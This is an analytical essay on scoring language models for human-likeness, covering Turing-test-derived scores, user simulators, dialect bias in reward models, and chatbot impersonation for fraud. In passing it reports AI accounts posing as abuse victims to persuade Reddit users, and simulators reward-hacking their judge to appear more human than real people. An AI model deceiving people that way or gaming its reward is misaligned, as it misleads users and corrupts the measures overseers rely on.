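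The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers' defence has some merit, because people who know they are in an experiment read more suspiciously. But it does not explain why the accounts needed to pose as victims of violence.

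### Fraud and the imitation of one person

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen warns that many people would like to use bots to obtain social security numbers or sell products. Speakers of smaller languages have long had some protection from foreign fraudsters because the fraudsters' messages were often clumsily worded. The Finnish test suggests that this protection is disappearing, and Segersven and Henttonen warn that trust in such cues can create "a false sense of security". However, they tested conversation between volunteers rather than scam messages, and there seem to be no figures on how much fraud in Finnish has grown as a result.

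People who treat language mistakes as a sign of a scam may also suspect honest writers, such as a recent immigrant writing to a landlord in Helsinki. Fraudsters who use chatbots no longer make those mistakes.

Many frauds depend on imitating someone the victim knows, which is harder than just passing as human. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one team member's messages to build a system that imitated that person. Friends and colleagues chatted with two partners for up to ten minutes about an invented problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper.

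When the system competed with a friend who was also imitating the researcher, the interrogator chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the researcher, the interrogator chose the researcher in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance. The second is compatible with friends recognising the researcher 82% of the time or doing no better than chance, so the system may be a much worse impostor than the first result suggests.

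In another test that Wellyanto and colleagues describe, imitations of a particular person worked much better on strangers than on acquaintances. This fits the other results in live chat. A stranger can only judge whether the messages sound like that kind of person, while a friend remembers how this person jokes or complains. Personal archives could weaken the friend's advantage. Commercial assistants can already connect to these archives, which contain the words of everyone who wrote to the owner, including people who never agreed to it.

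## Human-likeness as a score for language models

Developers can use the transcripts of one Turing test to train a machine for the next. In *HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026), a team at the University of Rochester took 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's tests, each with one human and one machine partner, and built a score from the differences:

1. GPT-5 read each pair, guessed which partner was human and gave reasons. The team condensed 2,735 reasons into 32 statements, such as "Uses lowercase texting style."
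2. GPT-5 rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each statement.
3. A logistic regression weighted the statements by how well they separated people from machines, and the team kept the 16 with the largest weights.

human-likeness score = Σ (rating × weight) − 2.662

A score of zero means a 50% probability that the partner was human. Brief, casual replies have the largest weight (1.37), followed by small typos and loose punctuation (0.71). Lowercase texting has a weight of 0.47.

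Suppose the formula gives a casual texter a 90% probability of being human. If the same person wrote more formally, their ratings could fall from 4 to 2 for brief, casual replies and from 4 to 1 for both lowercase and typos. Those changes would lower the score by 6.3 and the probability to about 2%.

The reference group is psychology undergraduates in San Diego and paid online participants, all chatting under a time limit. Hasan and colleagues also applied the score to conversations between doctors and patients about cancer. The human patients, played by actors, averaged −1.66, or a probability of about 16%. The chatbot patients averaged −4.68, so the score still tended to rank people above machines. But a threshold of zero would classify the average human patient as a machine.

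The team then trained models to prefer conversations with higher scores. In the final test, 69 people in the United States, all fluent in English, played a doctor and compared two chatbot patients. The trained version of one model won 62% of its comparisons, and the untrained version won 54%. Tentative preferences counted as partial wins. Training also made the model's conversations more alike on several of the 16 traits, including brevity.

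### Who sets the standard

Developers also grade human-likeness in simulated users, which are language models that play the customer or patient while a second model is tested. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a test of coding assistants, four annotators chose between real and simulated users and picked the simulated one 46% of the time, not significantly different from chance. In *VISTA* (2026), two annotators rated the language of simulated students and shoppers on a three-point scale. With so few annotators, one person's idea of how people write can change the result.

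Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, use a narrower standard, the individual user. A judge, itself a language model, reads a person's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one generated. It rates them from 1 (the person surely wrote the real one) to 7 (the person surely wrote the generated one), and the simulator's reward in training is:

reward = (min(rating, 5) − 1) / 6

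The cap at 5 was added because, in early trials, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated more human than the real ones. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes severe "reward hacking" of this kind with a simpler reward, which depended only on whether a judge called a sentence human. Even with the cap, paid participants chose the simulator's chat message over the real person's 57% of the time (±5 points). For Reddit comments, the figure was 50%.

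| Target | Whose writing is the standard | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Raters choose the more human chatbot (*HAL*, final test) | Whatever each rater thinks of as human | 69 people in the US |
| A formula scores a conversation (*HAL*) | Undergraduates and paid participants in Turing tests | GPT-5 |
| A simulator resembles real users (*SWE-Together*) | Users of coding assistants | Four annotators |
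| A simulator resembles one person (*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*) | That person's earlier messages | A language model, then 360 paid participants |

The individual standard is the fairest to unusual writers, because under it a simulator of a formal person should write formally. Its results still depend on the judge, and a simulator can learn to exploit whatever the judge overlooks.

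### HumT and what users prefer

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, calculate a score without asking raters. HumT measures how much more probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" than after "It said":

HumT = log ( [P("He said" + text) + P("She said" + text)] / P("It said" + text) )

GPT-2 calculates the probabilities for the first 300 characters of a text, and these are averaged over 100 runs. The score is the natural log of a ratio, so if the sum in the numerator is 1.5 times the probability in the denominator, the score is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. "Hello!" scores above zero and computer code scores below. The reference group is the people whose words follow "he said" and "she said" in GPT-2's training text, which is rooted in American English. Four students who knew the project checked the score against their own labels.

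HumT measures how personal and conversational a text sounds, not whether a person wrote it. People's answers scored higher than chatbots' answers to the same prompts, but ordinary web pages, most of them written by people, scored lower than chatbots' replies. Texts with more pronouns, especially "I", tend to score higher, while those with long words and analytical language tend to score lower. A person who writes formally can therefore score lower than a chatbot that opens with a greeting.

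Cheng and colleagues measured social traits in the same way, by changing the opening phrases. For femininity they compared "She said" with "He said", and for social closeness they compared phrases such as "My friend said" with "The stranger said". In chatbots' replies, HumT had a strong positive correlation with social closeness (0.87), a strong negative one with status (−0.80), and weaker positive ones with femininity (0.47) and warmth (0.45). Cheng and colleagues worry that human-sounding chatbots reinforce the stereotype of a friendly, subservient woman. Both scores in each correlation came from GPT-2, so the figures are better evidence of the associations in its training text than of how readers see a chatbot.

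In five collections of replies that people or other judges had compared, the preferred replies had lower HumT. The gap was largest in PRISM, a collection from about 1,500 people in 75 countries, where preferred replies were about 4% less human-like. For greetings, however, preferred replies were 3% more human-like. Preferences did not differ significantly by race, gender or age, but the analysis did not cover dialect.

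These gaps are small, and the replies differed in more than tone. In one pair, the losing reply only offered to help, while the winning one answered the question. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model to lower its HumT, people preferred the new replies in 40% of comparisons and the original model's in 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some people found the plainer replies more concise, and one objected to a machine claiming to be sorry. Overall, there is better evidence that users can do without a human tone than that they dislike it.

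### Two groups of raters and one score

An average over all users can also hide groups with opposite views. In an invented example, 100 people compare two replies to a question about a late parcel and choose the more human one. Reply A is "ugh sorry, looks like it's stuck at the depot. should be there tues". Reply B is "I apologise for the delay. Your parcel is at the depot and should arrive on Tuesday."

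| Raters | Choose A | Choose B | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 American students | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| 20 Kenyan office workers | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| All 100 | 65 | 35 | 65% |

A leads in the last row only because the developer recruited different numbers of people from each group. With equal numbers, the result would be a tie, but a developer who saw only that row would conclude that A is more human.

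To train a model on the pooled result, developers often convert the share p of raters who found A more human into a difference between the two replies' scores, ln(p / (1 − p)). Here the difference is 0.62 in favour of A. It would be 1.10 in favour of A for the students alone, and 1.10 in favour of B for the Kenyans alone. A model trained on the pooled score would learn to write like A to everyone, including people who find B more human.

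### Reward models and African American English

A reward model is a program that learns such scores. It stands in for human raters while a language model is trained, usually to judge which reply is more helpful or safer. The reward model's own training data can also teach it to prefer some people's English over others'. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English. The study used rules to rewrite 1,843 prompts, along with a better and a worse reply to each, in the dialect, for example by dropping "is" where the dialect allows it.

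On average, the reward models picked the better reply in 78% of the standard pairs and 74% of the rewritten ones, which means they made about 18% more mistakes on the rewritten pairs. The drop in accuracy ranged from one to seven percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favoured a reply that disclosed the PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

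All 17 also scored standard English higher than the same text in the dialect, even when the user's prompt was in the dialect. A chatbot trained with them would learn to answer African American English in standard English.

Results on human writing were mixed. Mire and colleagues used the crowd workers' pairs of tweets and standard translations described earlier, along with 346 similar pairs. Nine models significantly favoured the dialect version, six favoured the standard one and two favoured neither. Dialect speakers had rated the output of one set of rewriting rules as only moderately natural (3.01 out of 5), so the reward models may have penalised clumsy text as well as dialect. The human-written pairs are also an imperfect test, because they had no prompts and reward models normally judge replies to prompts. The four-point drop is good evidence about dialect produced by rules, but the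 drop for dialect that people write themselves could be smaller or larger.

### When the model uses the dialect

If reward models push chatbots away from African American English, an obvious remedy is to train chatbots to use it. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested how 498 Black Americans who use the dialect would respond to such a chatbot. Participants watched two short videos full of easily missed details and answered hard questions about them. One agent suggested answers in standard English and the other in African American English, and participants could accept each suggestion or rely on their own memory.

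Participants relied slightly more on the standard agent than on the one that used their dialect (a difference of 0.12 standard deviations), though the researchers had expected the opposite. Participants also trusted the standard agent more (0.19), found it more satisfying (0.20) and less frustrating (0.21), and preferred it overall (0.44). Neither agent gave a significantly stronger sense of a social presence. These figures cover the roughly 400 participants who recognised that one agent was using the dialect.

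One participant commented that the dialect agent "sounds like a joke and not natural", and another disliked the idea of someone who wasn't Black programming it. Others found the dialect agent fun or relatable. Some called the standard agent more professional, so part of the preference may reflect what people expect from a machine that answers factual questions.

The agents used stock phrases rather than live replies. GPT-4 had translated the phrases into African American English for the dialect agent, and the researchers kept those that at least four of five checkers recognised as the dialect. This probably favoured phrases with conspicuous dialect features, which may have made the agent sound exaggerated. The same design gave a different result with 487 speakers of Queer slang. They had no overall preference, and they felt more social presence but also more frustration with the agent that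 used their slang.

In a survey by Sandoval and colleagues, many Black Americans wanted to decide when a chatbot used the dialect. This is compatible with Basoah's result, because a person can want that choice and still choose standard English for a factual task. Sandoval's team also asked people to rate models' imitations of the dialect, and the raters judged some imitations to be more like something a Black American would say than transcripts of Black Americans talking. A developer who maximised that rating would train a model to exaggerate. Dunlap and McCoy found that models asked to write in the dialect produced stereotyped content about African Americans' upbringings in a very positive tone. Scoring the text for grammar or friendliness would not reveal these stereotypes.

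A chatbot could instead understand the dialect fully and reply in whichever variety the user picks. Making the reward models more accurate would help the chatbot understand the dialect and would not require it to imitate anyone.

### The wider problem

Dialect is one case of a more general question about which humans language models resemble. Researchers had described the models as performing like "humans" on psychological tests. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers with large collections of survey data from around the world. On cognitive tasks, the models most resembled people from WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic) societies. The resemblance fell as populations became less like those societies. The correlation was −0.70, so difference from WEIRD societies accounts for about half the variation in resemblance.

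The finding undermines any score that treats "human" as a single standard, because a model can match one population closely and another badly. But the finding concerns test answers, so it does not show that models write like Americans.

Prompting in another language does not seem to solve the problem. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* describes later work by Atari's team with 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language. Models underestimated how strongly non-Western populations held various moral values, even when the researchers asked the questions in local languages such as Arabic and Urdu.

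### Simulated customers and real ones

Simulated users turn this into a practical problem, because developers choose between products on the strength of tests with them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people, mostly English speakers in the United States. Each played a customer who wanted, say, to change a flight, and dealt with the same AI agent. The researchers combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four of the six concern behaviour and use this formula for each feature:

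match = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (simulator's rate + people's rate)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48 out of 100 (twice the lower rate, divided by the sum of the two rates). The best simulator had an overall index of 76.0, while separate batches of people compared with one another averaged 92.7. Simulators were more polite and cooperative than people and volunteered more information at once. Zhou and colleagues call simulation an "easy mode" because the agent completed up to 77.8% of tasks with simulators but 63.6% with real people.

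The formula compares averages, which is a weakness. A simulator that was polite in 15.3% of its turns would match the real customers perfectly on politeness, even if a few of those customers were very polite and many were blunt.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports results by group. People in four countries carried out retail tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. The calibration error in the table is the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users, averaged over six levels of difficulty.

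| Real users | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

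The agent served speakers of African American English worse, and the simulation predicted their results less accurately. A company that tested only with simulated customers would have missed both problems. The gap in success was largest among people over 55, at 19 points, though that group included only 22 speakers of African American English.

The differences between countries are less informative. Each country's group had about 40 people who did four tasks each, or roughly 27 attempts at each level of difficulty. Even a perfect simulator would have an error of around five points by chance, so errors of 15.6 and 18.9 are hard to tell apart. Success rates also did not differ significantly between countries.

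Seshadri and colleagues compared white speakers of standard English with Black speakers of African American English, so their study cannot isolate the effect of dialect. The gap in success did remain after they adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. *Lost in the Request* (2026) comes closer to isolating dialect because it varied the wording of requests to email agents while keeping the task the same. Dialect wording lowered performance on all three of its benchmarks. The test was deliberately a worst case, with dialect features used as densely as the evidence for each variety allowed, so the loss with ordinary messages is probably smaller.

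Newer simulators can be hard to tell from real users. For *TRACER* (2026), annotators compared real and simulated dialogues from 500 sessions and identified the real user 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. They had spotted general-purpose models in over 98% of cases, partly because the models' language was too regular. But someone who judges one pair at a time cannot notice that a set of simulated customers leaves out certain kinds of people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) looked at whole sets and found that 24 simulators missed much of the range of real behaviour in coding and writing tasks.

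Which model scores as most human-like also depends on the measure. In *MIMESIS* (2026), leading general models matched real users' style best, but a small model trained as a simulator was hardest to tell from a person. Even with that model, the judge was right about 89% of the time.

### The case for the target and the case against it

Realistic testing is the best reason to want human-like models. With a simulator, a developer can quickly repeat the same test after every change, which would be expensive with hundreds of paid participants. Some professional training also depends on realism. A medical student who practises on a simulated patient with perfect grammar and complete answers may be badly prepared for a frightened patient who leaves things out.

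Ease of use is a weaker reason. Some people find a human tone friendly and engaging, and it seems to help in greetings. But Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that in most exchanges users care more about getting information quickly. The researchers also cite work that links human-like chatbots to excessive trust and emotional dependence.

The more serious objection is impersonation. A simulator that learns from one person's messages can also forge messages from that person, as the developers of the Turing reward acknowledge. They suggest watermarks and better AI detectors as safeguards, but the more human-like a model's text becomes, the harder it is to detect. A detector that still catches the same share of machine text will eventually have to flag more people wrongly. Those people would include the reference group, such as the casual texters whom *HAL* took as its model. Writers outside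 the group would face a different risk, because readers used to casual machines may come to expect the same style from people.

### Naming, separating or replacing the score

The easiest remedy is to describe the people used for comparison, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. A developer could describe *HAL*'s score as resemblance to American undergraduates and paid participants in short chats, so a hospital in Lagos would know to be careful with it. But a label doesn't change what the model learns, and people tend to drop it when they quote the score.

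Reporting scores by group would have shown the disagreement about the parcel replies, but it takes more raters. With 20 Kenyan raters, the estimate that 25% chose A has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. The developer would need roughly 290 Kenyan raters to reduce that to five points. A group's score can also hide disagreement within the group, as the mixed comments about the dialect agent show.

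For most assistants, a direct measure of usefulness or accuracy is better than either. Seshadri and colleagues found an 11-point gap between dialect groups by counting completed tasks, without deciding who sounded human. Automatic counts also need checking. In Zhou's study, real users disagreed with the software on 71% of the interactions it marked as failures, which they considered successful, and on 33% of those it marked as successes, which they considered failures or only partly successful. A developer would therefore need to ask some users from each group whether they got what they wanted.

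A language model meant to imitate people, such as a simulated patient for training doctors, still has to be scored on human-likeness, not usefulness alone. It should be compared with the people it represents. A hospital could ask its own patients, including those who speak formally or in a second language, whether the simulated patients sound like them.
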